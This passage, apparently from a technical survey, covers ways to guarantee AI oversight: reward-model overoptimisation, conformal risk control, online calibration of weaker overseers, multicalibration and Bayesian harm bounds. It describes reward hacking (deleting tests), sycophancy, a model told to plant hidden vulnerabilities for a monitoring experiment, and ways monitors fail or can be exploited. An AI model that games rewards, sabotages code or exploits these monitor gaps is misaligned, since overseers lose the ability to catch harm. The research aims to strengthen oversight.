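| 0 | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 19.9% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 97.4% | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Moderate training helps a lot, but more training undoes the gain. Meanwhile, the predicted reward keeps rising, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. The safe value of β also depends on where the data came from. If people labelled the outputs of an older model, and the current model already deletes tests 5 percent of the time and fixes 55 percent of bugs, training with β = 10 leads it to delete tests about 20 percent of the time instead of 0.4 percent.

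*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between a policy's predicted and true reward by the reward model's root mean squared error times a *coverage coefficient*. This coefficient is the root mean square, over the data, of the ratio of the policy's share of each output to the data's share. For the agent that deletes every test, the coefficient is about 31.6 and the root mean squared error is about 0.0316, which gives a bound of 1, equal to the true gap. At β = 10, the coefficient is about 1.3 and the bound is 0.04. The penalty is the same under the predicted and true rewards, so it cancels out of the gap and helps only by keeping the coefficient small.

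More labels of the same kind don't necessarily solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data for the reward model. Training the policy changes D, and if no reward model in the class is right everywhere, the best comparator for the old outputs may not be the best for the new ones.

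### Retraining and choosing what to label

Developers usually respond by collecting fresh human judgements on the current model's outputs, refitting the reward model and training again. In the coding example, this works in a single round, because every output people review after training deletes a test. In general, it works only if people recognise the bad outputs before they do lasting damage. Each round also requires new labels and a new training run, which is expensive, and the new run shifts the output distribution again.

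Dandapanthula and colleagues try to find errors in the existing judge, a cheap AI stand-in for expert ratings, before the main training run. They label outputs that cover the policies training might produce, instead of outputs typical of the current model. Their method, *envelope sampling*, starts from a model optimised against the judge and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs. They prove that the regret is at most β/2 times a coverage factor times the variance of the judge's remaining error on the labelled distribution. Envelope sampling has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any way of choosing what to label. The proof assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's scores. They acknowledge that one usually can't verify this.

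One experiment used a language model that answers trivia questions after the user has voiced belief in a wrong answer. The model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising against it raised the error rate to 37.7 percent. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's typical answers left the error rate above 33 percent, while using 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope lowered it to 2.1 percent. Collecting all 116 relevant labels took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

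In a second experiment, models wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and the judge overrated notes with invented vital signs. Before training, 1.6 percent of notes contained three or more invented signs. That share rose to 19.8 percent after training against a judge corrected with eight typical notes, but was 1.0 percent when the judge was corrected with eight envelope notes. A stronger AI model supplied the "true" ratings, so the experiment shows that a weak judge can move closer to a strong one on the outputs that matter, but not whether physicians would agree with either.

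### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods start with an existing system and adjust how cautious it is until its risk falls below a chosen limit, α. In the basic version, conformal risk control, the user has n labelled cases and a threshold that makes the system safer as it tightens. The user picks the loosest threshold for which

(total loss on the n cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

A theorem restated in *CARE* (2026) shows that the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. For example, with 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1 percent, the threshold may let through at most nine violations. The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the next case has the largest possible loss.

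This guarantee is absolute because the class contains a comparator that the user knows has zero loss. That comparator is the monitor with the strictest threshold, which blocks everything and so lets through no violations. In exchange, the user gives up usefulness, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

Rare harms remain difficult to bound because there are few labelled examples of them. Even with no violations among the n cases, the left side of the formula is 1/(n + 1), so no limit below that can be certified. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 labelled examples of fields containing credentials in any one calibration set. They wanted a limit of 1 percent for those fields, but the smallest they could certify averaged between 6.7 and 63.6 percent, depending on the model.

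The theorem also assumes that the labelled cases and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probability. Its limit holds on average over possible sets of labelled cases, so an unlucky set can yield a threshold whose real risk is above α. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves that if the distribution shifts, the expected risk can rise by as much as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to any event. A distance of 0.05 raises a 1 percent limit to 6 percent. The coding agent's distance from its starting point after full training is 0.999, which leaves no useful limit. Milder shifts can also break the limit. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), conformal risk control exceeded a 5 percent limit in all ten runs on each of two shifted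 versions of a set of maths problems, with risks of 5.4 and 14.6 percent.

When the agent's own new policy causes the shift, the developer can correct for it because they know how likely each action is under both the old policy and the new one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) reweights data from a safe old policy by the ratio of those probabilities, up to a cap. It then searches from low caps to high ones for the highest cap at which the new policy's estimated risk, plus a margin, stays within the risk limit. In the coding example, a cap of 10 would keep deletions to 1 percent or less. The guarantee applies to average loss and assumes that the tasks keep coming from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a world that changes in response to the agent.

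### Calibrating overseers during deployment

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do without a separate calibration set and without exchangeability. They build on *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), which calibrates decisions directly instead of the predictions behind them. Each step works as follows:

1. A capable agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U. One of the actions is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
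2. Weaker overseers score every action. An action's penalty, Δ, adds up how far each overseer's score for it lies from the same overseer's score for the fallback.
3. The system takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where λ is the current level of caution.
4. Someone observes the loss ℓ, between 0 and 1, and the system adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where η is a step size. Caution rises after a violation and falls slightly after a harmless action.

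Let λ_max be a level of caution at which the system always takes the fallback. Above that level there are no losses, so λ starts to fall again and can never exceed λ_max + η. But the total change in λ is η times the amount by which the total loss exceeds αt. Over t steps, starting from λ_0, the average loss is therefore at most

α + ((λ_max − λ_0)/η + 1)/t

With α = 0.05, η = 0.3, λ_0 = 0 and λ_max = 3, the system can incur at most 11 violations beyond its 5 percent quota. The total is therefore at most 26 violations in the first 300 steps (8.7 percent) and 511 in the first 10,000 (5.1 percent). This bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses.

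The theorem makes no assumptions about the distribution, but it requires that the fallback never causes a loss and that every other action gets a positive penalty. It also requires someone to observe the true loss after every step. Delaying this feedback by up to k steps adds at most k violations. Random errors in the feedback cancel out over time, but systematic errors do not. If an audit catches only one violation in ten, the system can hold the recorded rate at 5 percent while the true rate is 50 percent.

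Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers and scored the patches after seeing four random files from the project. The least thorough patch served as the fallback.

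| Setting | Chosen patches with a vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% limit | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% limit | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% limit | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates tracked the limits closely, but at a 5 percent limit, the system kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that the unconstrained agent gained over the fallback. The system gave up less in a text-based adventure game with labelled ethical violations, where a 10 percent limit cut violations from 21.5 to 10.9 percent and the average reward from 54 to 49. In the software tests, when the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20 to 80 percent midway through a run, the violation rate at a 5 percent limit stayed near 6 percent, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold let through 18.2 percent. The researchers knew which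 patches carried a vulnerability, so the system always received the correct loss, but an overseer of a more capable agent often wouldn't have that information.

A good record also weakens the protection, much as unused regret did in the previous section. In the version the theorem covers, λ can fall below zero, and the system then favours actions that the overseers score differently from the fallback. With the numbers above, 10,000 harmless steps would lower λ to −150, and the agent could then commit more than 500 violations in a row before the system returned to the fallback. In the software experiment, λ could not fall below zero, which limits such a run to 11 violations.

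Eleven violations are still too many if one could be catastrophic, and Overman and Bayati say that their method is not well suited to extremely rare disasters. Setting α to zero would stop caution from ever falling, but the system would still have to incur violations, up to 11 in this example, to learn how much caution it needs. It would avoid this only if it started at λ_max and always fell back.

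## Calibration and the tests a forecaster has to pass

Many monitors attach a probability to each action, such as a 1 percent chance that it is harmful, instead of simply flagging it or letting it pass. Nobody can check such a forecast against a single action, which turns out to be either harmful or harmless. *Calibration* is the usual standard for checking many forecasts together. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability v, a share v turn out positive. Let p(x) be the forecast for case x, and let y be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The condition, for every v that the forecaster uses, is

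E[y | p(x) = v] = v

The most common measure of how far a forecaster falls short is the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

ECE = E[ |E[y | p(x)] − p(x)| ]

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), we group the cases by forecast, find the gap between the forecast and the actual rate in each group, and average the gaps over all cases. If a monitor forecasts a 10 percent chance of harm for half of the actions and 20 percent for the rest, and the actual rates of harm are 12 and 15 percent, the gaps are 2 and 5 percentage points and the ECE is 0.035.

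### The monitor that gives every action 1 percent

If 1 percent of an agent's actions are harmful, a monitor that gives every action a 1 percent chance of being harmful is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers can't use it to decide which actions to examine first. A sharper monitor can also be perfectly calibrated if it gives 2 percent of the actions a 40 percent chance of being harmful and the rest a chance of about 0.2 percent. Suppose the agent takes a million actions a day, 10,000 of them harmful, and reviewers have time for 20,000. They would find about 8,000 harmful actions with the sharper monitor and about 200 with the constant one.

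The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, does separate the two monitors. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) starts from a classic result that splits this score into two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and the actual rate among the cases that received it. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. Both monitors have a calibration part of zero, but the refinement part is 0.0099 for the constant monitor and 0.0068 for the sharper one (lower is better).

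A calibrated forecaster can be worse than a miscalibrated one. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives an example in which rainy and dry days alternate. A forecast of 50 percent every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Forecasts of 90 percent for every rainy day and 10 percent for every dry day are each off by 10 points, but they have a better Brier score of 0.01.

Calibration gives a guarantee to people who act on the forecasts. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "no surprises" and "no regrets". Suppose that inspecting an action costs $1 and missing a harmful one costs $50, so inspection pays whenever the chance of harm is above 2 percent. A company that trusts the constant monitor inspects nothing and expects to lose $0.50 per action. It does lose that much on average, so it has no surprises.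 It also has no regrets, because a constant forecast gives it no way to single out actions, and inspecting all of them would cost $1 each. With the sharper monitor, the company inspects 2 percent of the actions and loses $0.12 per action, again with no surprises and no regrets.

Calibration is therefore a relative guarantee. The comparison class contains every rule that bases the decision on the forecast alone, and if the forecast is uninformative, all of those rules are poor. Foster and Hart prove that in a repeated decision problem, the calibration score, measured in the units of that problem, equals the regret of someone who always takes the best action for the forecast. Calibration error vanishes if and only if regret vanishes for all bounded payoffs at once.

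### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about what produces it. A good calibration record therefore doesn't show, by itself, that a forecaster understands the process.

The randomness is essential. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and learns each forecast in advance. The opponent makes it rain if the forecast is below 50 percent and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is at least 50 points off. The opponent can do the same to a forecaster who follows a fixed rule by working out each forecast from the rule. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives an example of the remedy, in which the forecaster announces 30 percent or 60 percent with equal probability and the opponent has to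 choose the weather before learning which.

In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra prove a version of the theorem with game theory:

1. Treat forecasting as a game over a fixed number of rounds. The forecaster may announce only 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and wants a low calibration score. The opponent wants a high one.
2. Suppose the opponent had to reveal its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then compute the chance of rain in each round and announce the nearest permitted value. Over enough rounds, the actual frequencies would settle close to the forecasts, and the expected calibration score would be at most 1/k.
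3. By the minimax theorem, a player in such a game can guarantee the same result without advance knowledge of the opponent's strategy, provided the player may randomise. So some randomised way of forecasting keeps the expected score at or below 1/k on every sequence.

The forecaster in step 2 uses knowledge of the weather, which step 3 makes unnecessary. The full theorem also covers opponents who react to earlier forecasts. A monitor that receives an audit result after every action could therefore become calibrated without examining the actions, even if the agent tried to make the monitor miscalibrated.

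More demanding tests catch some ignorant forecasters. If outcomes repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, a constant forecast of 50 percent matches the frequency of 1s overall, in the odd rounds and in the even rounds. It fails on the rounds that follow two zeros, because the next outcome is always 1. However, Foster and Vohra report a proof that a randomised forecaster can pass any countable collection of such checks, including every check that a computer program could carry out.

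Sandroni proved a more general theorem about tests that reach a verdict after a finite number of rounds. If such a test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least 95 percent of the time, then some forecaster with no such knowledge also passes it at least 95 percent of the time, whatever happens. This is because a finite test that must pass the informed forecaster, whatever the true probabilities are, has to pass a great many forecasters.

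One way around this result is to limit the forecaster's computation. Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, so Foster and Vohra advise suspicion when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. Another way is to compare forecasters with each other. A test by Feinberg and Stewart checks whether each forecaster remains calibrated on the rounds that a rival's forecasts pick out, and an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing it. This gives a company a reason to run two independent monitors and look closely at the actions on which they disagree.

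### Calibration as indistinguishability

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives another explanation of why the constant monitor passes. It compares the real outcome of each action with a simulated outcome, which is harmful with the forecast probability p(x). A *distinguisher* is a test that takes a forecast and an outcome and classifies the outcome as real or simulated. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such distinguisher does better than chance. The constant monitor is perfectly calibrated because it gives every action the same forecast, and 1 percent of outcomes are harmful in both the real and the simulated data.

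The ECE equals the advantage of the best possible distinguisher, so it is a strict measure, but small changes in the forecasts can change it a lot. Gopalan and Hu consider two equally common cases, one always negative and the other always positive. A forecast of 50 percent for both gives an ECE of zero. Changing the forecasts to 49.9 percent for the negative case and 50.1 percent for the positive case raises the ECE to 0.499, even though the forecasts have hardly changed and now rank the cases correctly.

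The ECE is also hard to measure. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) points out that an auditor needs many actions with a score of 3.17 percent to check that 3.17 percent of them are harmful. If scores rarely repeat, no fixed number of samples is enough in general. *Smooth calibration error* avoids both problems by allowing only distinguishers whose output changes gradually with the forecast. By that measure, the forecasts of 49.9 and 50.1 percent are almost perfectly calibrated. However, this makes even calibration relative to a chosen set of tests.

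### From multiaccuracy to omniprediction

The distinguishers so far receive the score but not the action. Theorists obtain stronger guarantees by letting the tests depend on the action as well. Let C be a set of functions c(x) with values between −1 and 1. In the simplest case, c picks out a group, with value 1 for its members and 0 for everything else. A predictor is *multiaccurate* for C if, for every c in C,

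|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance. For a group, this means that the average forecast nearly matches the actual rate. *Multicalibration* requires the forecasts to be calibrated within every group. In between lies *calibrated multiaccuracy*, which combines multiaccuracy for the groups with calibration over the whole population.

Suppose that three monitors each score 200 file deletions and 200 emails, and that 30 percent of each kind are harmful. Every monitor gives 20 percent to half of each kind and 40 percent to the other half. These are the actual rates of harm:

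| Monitor | Deletions scored 20% | Deletions scored 40% | Emails scored 20% | Emails scored 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccurate only | 50% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Multiaccurate and calibrated | 10% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Multicalibrated | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

All three monitors are multiaccurate, since the average score and the average rate of harm are both 30 percent for each kind of action. But the top monitor ranks actions backwards, because 40 percent of the actions it scores at 20 percent are harmful, compared with 20 percent of those it scores at 40 percent. The middle monitor is calibrated over all actions combined, which corrects the ranking overall, but its scores still don't help identify which emails are harmful, and they understate the differences in risk between deletions. Under multicalibration, 40 percent of the actions scored at 40 percent are harmful, among both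 emails and deletions.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, put these properties into one framework. A predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a set of distinguishers if none of them can tell real outcomes from simulated ones by more than a small margin ε. What the framework adds is a choice of how much access the distinguishers have to the predictor:

- If they receive only the case and its outcome, the requirement is essentially multiaccuracy.
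- If they also receive the forecast for that case, it is essentially multicalibration.
- They may be allowed to query the predictor on other cases too.
- At the top level, they may read its code.

Query access helps an auditor a great deal, because the auditor can use the predictor's answers on easier cases to check harder ones that would otherwise take too long to work out. Meeting the stricter standard is correspondingly expensive. For tests of size s, a predictor at either of the two lower levels needs a size of about s/ε². For tests that make q queries, the known construction multiplies s by q raised to a power of order 1/ε², and Dwork and colleagues give evidence that a cost of this kind is unavoidable. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software should at least be able to query it, and not just see its past predictions. (Some debate protocols rest on a related standard,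 accepting estimates that a debater cannot fault.)

None of these definitions mentions the losses of the people who use the forecasts. *Omniprediction*, which Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, introduced, is a promise about exactly that. Developers train one predictor, and each user later converts its forecasts into actions to suit their own loss ℓ, with a conversion rule k. The predictor is an omnipredictor for a family of losses if, for every ℓ in the family, there is a rule k for which

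E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ min E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε

with the minimum over C. A company that loses $50 from a missed violation and one that loses $1,000 could then share a monitor. The $50 company would inspect actions scored above 2 percent and the $1,000 company those above 0.1 percent, and each would do nearly as well as the best rule in C for its own costs.

### A useless predictor that passes every test

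*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows by example that a predictor can pass all the tests in C and still do worse than a blank guess. In the example, each case consists of n independent random bits, x_1 to x_n, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label is the last bit, so y = x_n. We can think of the bits as answers to n yes-or-no questions about an action, where the last answer alone determines whether the action is harmful. Forecasts now run from −1 to 1 and stand for the average label, so a forecast of 0 means even odds.

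The tests are all *symmetric functions*, which means their values can depend on how many bits are +1 but not on which ones.

Consider the predictor p(x) = x_1, which copies the first bit. That bit is independent of the label. To pass a test c exactly, the predictor needs

E[c(x)(x_n − x_1)] = 0

Swapping the first and last bits of every string doesn't change the average, because all strings are equally likely. The swap also leaves c(x) unchanged, because c is symmetric, but it reverses the sign of x_n − x_1. The average therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero, and the predictor passes every symmetric test with no error.

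Its average squared loss is 2, because the first and last bits agree half the time, for a loss of 0, and disagree half the time, for a loss of 4. That is twice the loss of always forecasting 0, yet always forecasting 0 fails one of the tests. If c is the average of all n bits, E[c(x)(x_n − 0)] is 1/n instead of zero.

The best symmetric predictor is the average of all the bits, (x_1 + … + x_n)/n, since the count of +1 bits gives no clue to their positions. Its loss is

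1 − 2/n + 1/n = 1 − 1/n

where 1 is the average of x_n², 2/n comes from the one bit that the forecast shares with the label, and 1/n is the average square of the forecast. With 101 bits, the loss is about 0.99.

The bits x_2 to x_(n−1) pass every test for the same reason as x_1. So does the average of the first t bits, for any t below n. This average shares no bit with the label, so the middle term disappears and the loss is

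1 + 1/t

Averaging 10 predictors lowers the loss from 2 to 1.1, and averaging 100 lowers it to 1.01, within 0.02 of the best symmetric predictor for 101 bits. The average is still independent of the label, but it becomes better calibrated because the errors partly cancel and the forecasts move towards 0, which is the right forecast for someone with no information. The label averages 0 whatever x_1 is, so the ECE of x_1 is 1, while that of the 100-bit average is about 0.08.

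### What calibration adds to multiaccuracy

With 101 bits, the best symmetric predictor was hardly better than a forecast of 0, so there was little to lose. There is more to lose with three bits, because their majority vote is a symmetric function that matches the label, the last bit, 75 percent of the time. The predictor x_1 still passes every symmetric test but matches the label 50 percent of the time. Reinterpreting its forecasts doesn't help, because the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1 after either forecast.

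Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, had already found the general pattern. They measure success by correlation with the label, which is 0 for a coin flip, 0.5 for a guess that is right 75 percent of the time and 1 for a perfect guess. Even if the class contains a function with correlation 0.5, a multiaccurate predictor may do no better than a coin flip, however its outputs are reinterpreted. If the best function in the class has a correlation α above 0.5, the predictor's correlation is at least 2α − 1, so a best correlation of 0.8 guarantees at least 0.6.

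Calibration closes the gap completely. Casacuberta and colleagues show that a predictor that is both multiaccurate and calibrated does as well as the best function in the class, which is the agnostic guarantee of PAC learning. Suppose that some function in the class is right 75 percent of the time, and that forecasts again range from 0 to 100 percent. A multiaccurate predictor has to reproduce that function's correlation with the label, so its forecasts must lie at least 25 points from 50 percent on average. If they are also calibrated, someone who always bets on the likelier outcome is right 50 percent of the time plus that average distance, so at least 75 percent.

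Combining multiaccuracy with overall calibration also takes little computation. The standard algorithms repeatedly call a learner that finds slight correlations. If both the tolerance and the learner's advantage are 0.1, multiaccuracy takes on the order of 100 calls, with or without calibration, while multicalibration takes on the order of a million. Many ordinary training methods already produce some form of multiaccuracy, and developers can add overall calibration with standard software.

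Multicalibration is harder to achieve, but it allows good decisions under many losses. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor multicalibrated for C is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that don't change too steeply. It competes with weighted sums of a few functions from C as well as with C itself. The result can fail for losses that aren't convex, and for rules that apply a cut-off to a function in C.

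A predictor can compete with every function in a class C without being calibrated, according to *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026). If half of all actions are harmful and no function in C is correlated with harm, a forecast of 50 percent for every action competes with the class. If the forecast then rises to 100 percent for every harmful action and stays at 50 percent for the harmless ones, the predictor still competes with the class, because each change moves a forecast towards the truth. But its average forecast is now 75 percent, while only 50 percent of the actions are harmful. A company could use this predictor to choose which actions to inspect, but not to estimate how much harm to expect.

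### Learning from repeated queries

Calibrating x_1 on its own just turns it into a constant forecast of 0, which is no help if the aim is to match the majority vote. Casacuberta and colleagues get further by requesting several multiaccurate predictors, each of which has to add something to the ones before:

1. Obtain a multiaccurate predictor.
2. Average all the predictors obtained so far, and group the cases by the value of that average.
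3. Obtain a new predictor that is multiaccurate within each group, and return to step 2.
4. After enough rounds, combine the successive averages into a final predictor.

In step 3, the algorithm keeps the real labels inside a group and uses labels from the previous predictor everywhere else. This lets it apply an ordinary multiaccuracy method without changing the distribution of cases.

An example with three bits illustrates the idea. The method may return x_1 first and x_2 next, both useless. The average of these two bits is −1, 0 or 1, and within each group the number of +1 bits among all three determines x_3. Only the label itself can now pass the symmetric tests, so the third predictor has to be x_3. The average of all three predictors is the best symmetric predictor, and its sign is the majority vote.

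In general, agnostic learning, which means matching the best function in C to within ε, takes on the order of 1/ε⁵ calls to a multiaccuracy method. Theorists already knew how to achieve multiaccuracy with on the order of 1/ε² calls to an agnostic learner. The two tasks are therefore equally hard, up to a polynomial factor in 1/ε, even though a single multiaccurate model may have no predictive value.

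### What remains relative

The equivalence assumes a fixed and known distribution of cases. A trained predictor's properties, like PAC bounds, may no longer hold once an agent changes its behaviour in response to the monitor. Foster and Vohra's theorem allows for such an agent, but it guarantees only calibration.

Even on a fixed distribution, the strongest of these properties depend on what C contains. In the symmetric example, the average of all 101 bits is perfectly calibrated and multicalibrated for every symmetric test, and it has the lowest loss of any symmetric predictor. That loss is 0.99, while a rule that reads the last bit has a loss of zero. Adding the single test c(x) = x_n to C would be enough to reject the average.

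Enlarging the class helps only as far as someone can compute the added tests. Dwork and colleagues describe a world in which half of all cases are certain to be positive and half are certain to be negative, but no efficient observer can tell which are which. A forecast of 50 percent for every case then passes all efficient tests, although it is wrong about every case. They acknowledge that a learner can therefore arrive at an incorrect model whose errors no efficient test would detect. Similarly, suppose that 1 percent of an agent's actions are harmful and that no test in C can distinguish them from its harmless ones. A monitor that assigns every action a 1 percent probability of harm is then multicalibrated for C and is also an omnipredictor.

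## Bayesian harm estimates and staying close to a trusted policy

A forecaster can also work from explicit hypotheses about how harm happens and reweight them as evidence arrives. A *Bayesian mixture* gives each hypothesis h an initial weight w(h), its *prior*, and these weights sum to 1. The mixture's forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each observation, the mixture multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The updated weight is the hypothesis's *posterior*.

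### What a mixture guarantees

The usual measure here is the *log loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50 percent costs 0.69 and a forecast of 1 percent costs 4.6, in units called nats. (One bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.) Over a sequence of observations x, the losses add up to −ln of the probability of the whole sequence. The mixture's probability M(x) is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, so it is at least as large as any single term:

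M(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x)

Taking logarithms gives

loss of M ≤ loss of h + ln(1/w(h))

This regret bound holds for any sequence and doesn't grow with its length. A hypothesis with a weight of 2^−100 can beat the mixture by at most 69.3 nats in total, or an average of 0.007 nats per forecast over 10,000 forecasts. The method is a special case of exponential weights, with log loss and a learning rate of 1.

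The comparison class contains every hypothesis with a positive weight. The mixture forecasts almost as well as the true hypothesis if that hypothesis is in the class. If the true hypothesis has zero weight, ln(1/0) is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. More data can't help, because updating multiplies the weight, which stays at zero. Suppose an agent causes harm exactly when it uses two particular tools together, which happens in 1 percent of tasks, and every hypothesis in the mixture gives all tasks the same chance of harm. The mixture settles on 1 percent for every task, which makes it as uninformative as the constant monitor in the previous section.

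Even when the true hypothesis is in the class, the bound limits only the mixture's total loss. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 2^−100 and predicts that some new action will certainly cause a disaster, while all the others predict that it certainly won't. The mixture puts the chance of disaster at about one in 10^30. If the company goes ahead, the disaster happens and the mixture loses 69.3 nats, which is exactly as much as the guarantee allows, and its forecasts are perfect from then on.

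### Bounding harm under the unknown true hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replace the average with the most worrying hypothesis that is still plausible. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, one of which is correct. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct member foresees, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's.

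Some hypotheses are more plausible than others, so the method weighs them by their posterior probability. The first version assumes independent observations from a fixed source and uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and predicted chance of harm. With enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior. The chosen hypothesis then has a posterior no higher than the true one's but a product at least as large, so its predicted chance of harm must be at least as high as the true chance. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

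A second version allows the data to depend on what came before, as they do when an agent is acting. It relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior.
2. Keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it.
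3. Take the highest chance of harm that any of the remaining hypotheses predicts, and block the action if it exceeds a chosen limit.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis stays in the set at every step. As long as it does, the highest harm estimate in the set is an upper bound on the real chance of harm.

Suppose three hypotheses have posteriors of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and their estimates of the chance of harm are 0.1, 2 and 60 percent. The weighted average is 0.87 percent, so a company with a 1 percent limit would allow the action. With α = 0.05, the third hypothesis drops out of the set and the bound is 2 percent. With α = 0.005, it stays in and the bound is 60 percent. Both settings block the action, but the theorem applies only if α is small enough, and that threshold depends on the true hypothesis's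 prior probability, which nobody knows. If that prior is 2^−100 and δ is 1 percent, α must be below about 8 × 10^−33. Almost any hypothesis that the data haven't practically eliminated then stays in the set, and for most actions at least one of them will probably predict harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among 10 options. Each option has 10 yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features earn a reward. The device "explodes", ending the episode, if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the options that pay best are also the most dangerous. The mixture contained all 1,024 possible rules with equal weights. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps with each safeguard:

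- With α near zero, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward.
- With α near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. It usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of harm was 50 percent.
- With α in between, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

For a failure probability of 5 percent, the theorem requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is so low that the safeguard allows almost nothing. A valid bound also doesn't guarantee that the chosen limit is sensible. When the limit was 10 percent per action, even a safeguard that knew the hidden rule let many episodes end in an explosion, because taking a 10 percent risk 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

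Outside such games, the truth may not be in the class at all. With independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, but closeness is averaged over all observations, so the closest hypothesis can still be wrong about a rare harm. Even a class that contains the truth can also contain a false hypothesis that fits the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypothesis "this variable is 1 when harm occurs" with "this variable is 1 when the system records harm". The two make identical predictions until the recording system fails, and at the first failure the second hypothesis, which is wrong, fits the data better. Both should still be in the set before that, so the safeguard could block the first act of tampering if the first hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

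Exact posteriors over rich hypotheses also take far too much computation, so a real system would need a neural network to approximate them. Current language models are a doubtful substitute. According to earlier work cited in *Latent Coherence* (2026), their probability judgements break simple rules, such as the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a guarantee for such an approximation. Developers would train a predictor towards the posterior on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its predictions. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If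 R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The paper proves the inequality but only argues that R and C are small. The guarantee is explicitly relative to the posterior, because a predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it is harmful in expectation under the posterior. The paper leaves open whether the posterior captures the real hazards.

### Quantilizers

Developers can avoid estimating harm by keeping the system close to a *base policy* they already trust, such as the behaviour of a careful employee. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple way to do this, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the base policy's actions by how well they serve some goal and picks at random from the top share q, such as the best 1 percent when q = 0.01.

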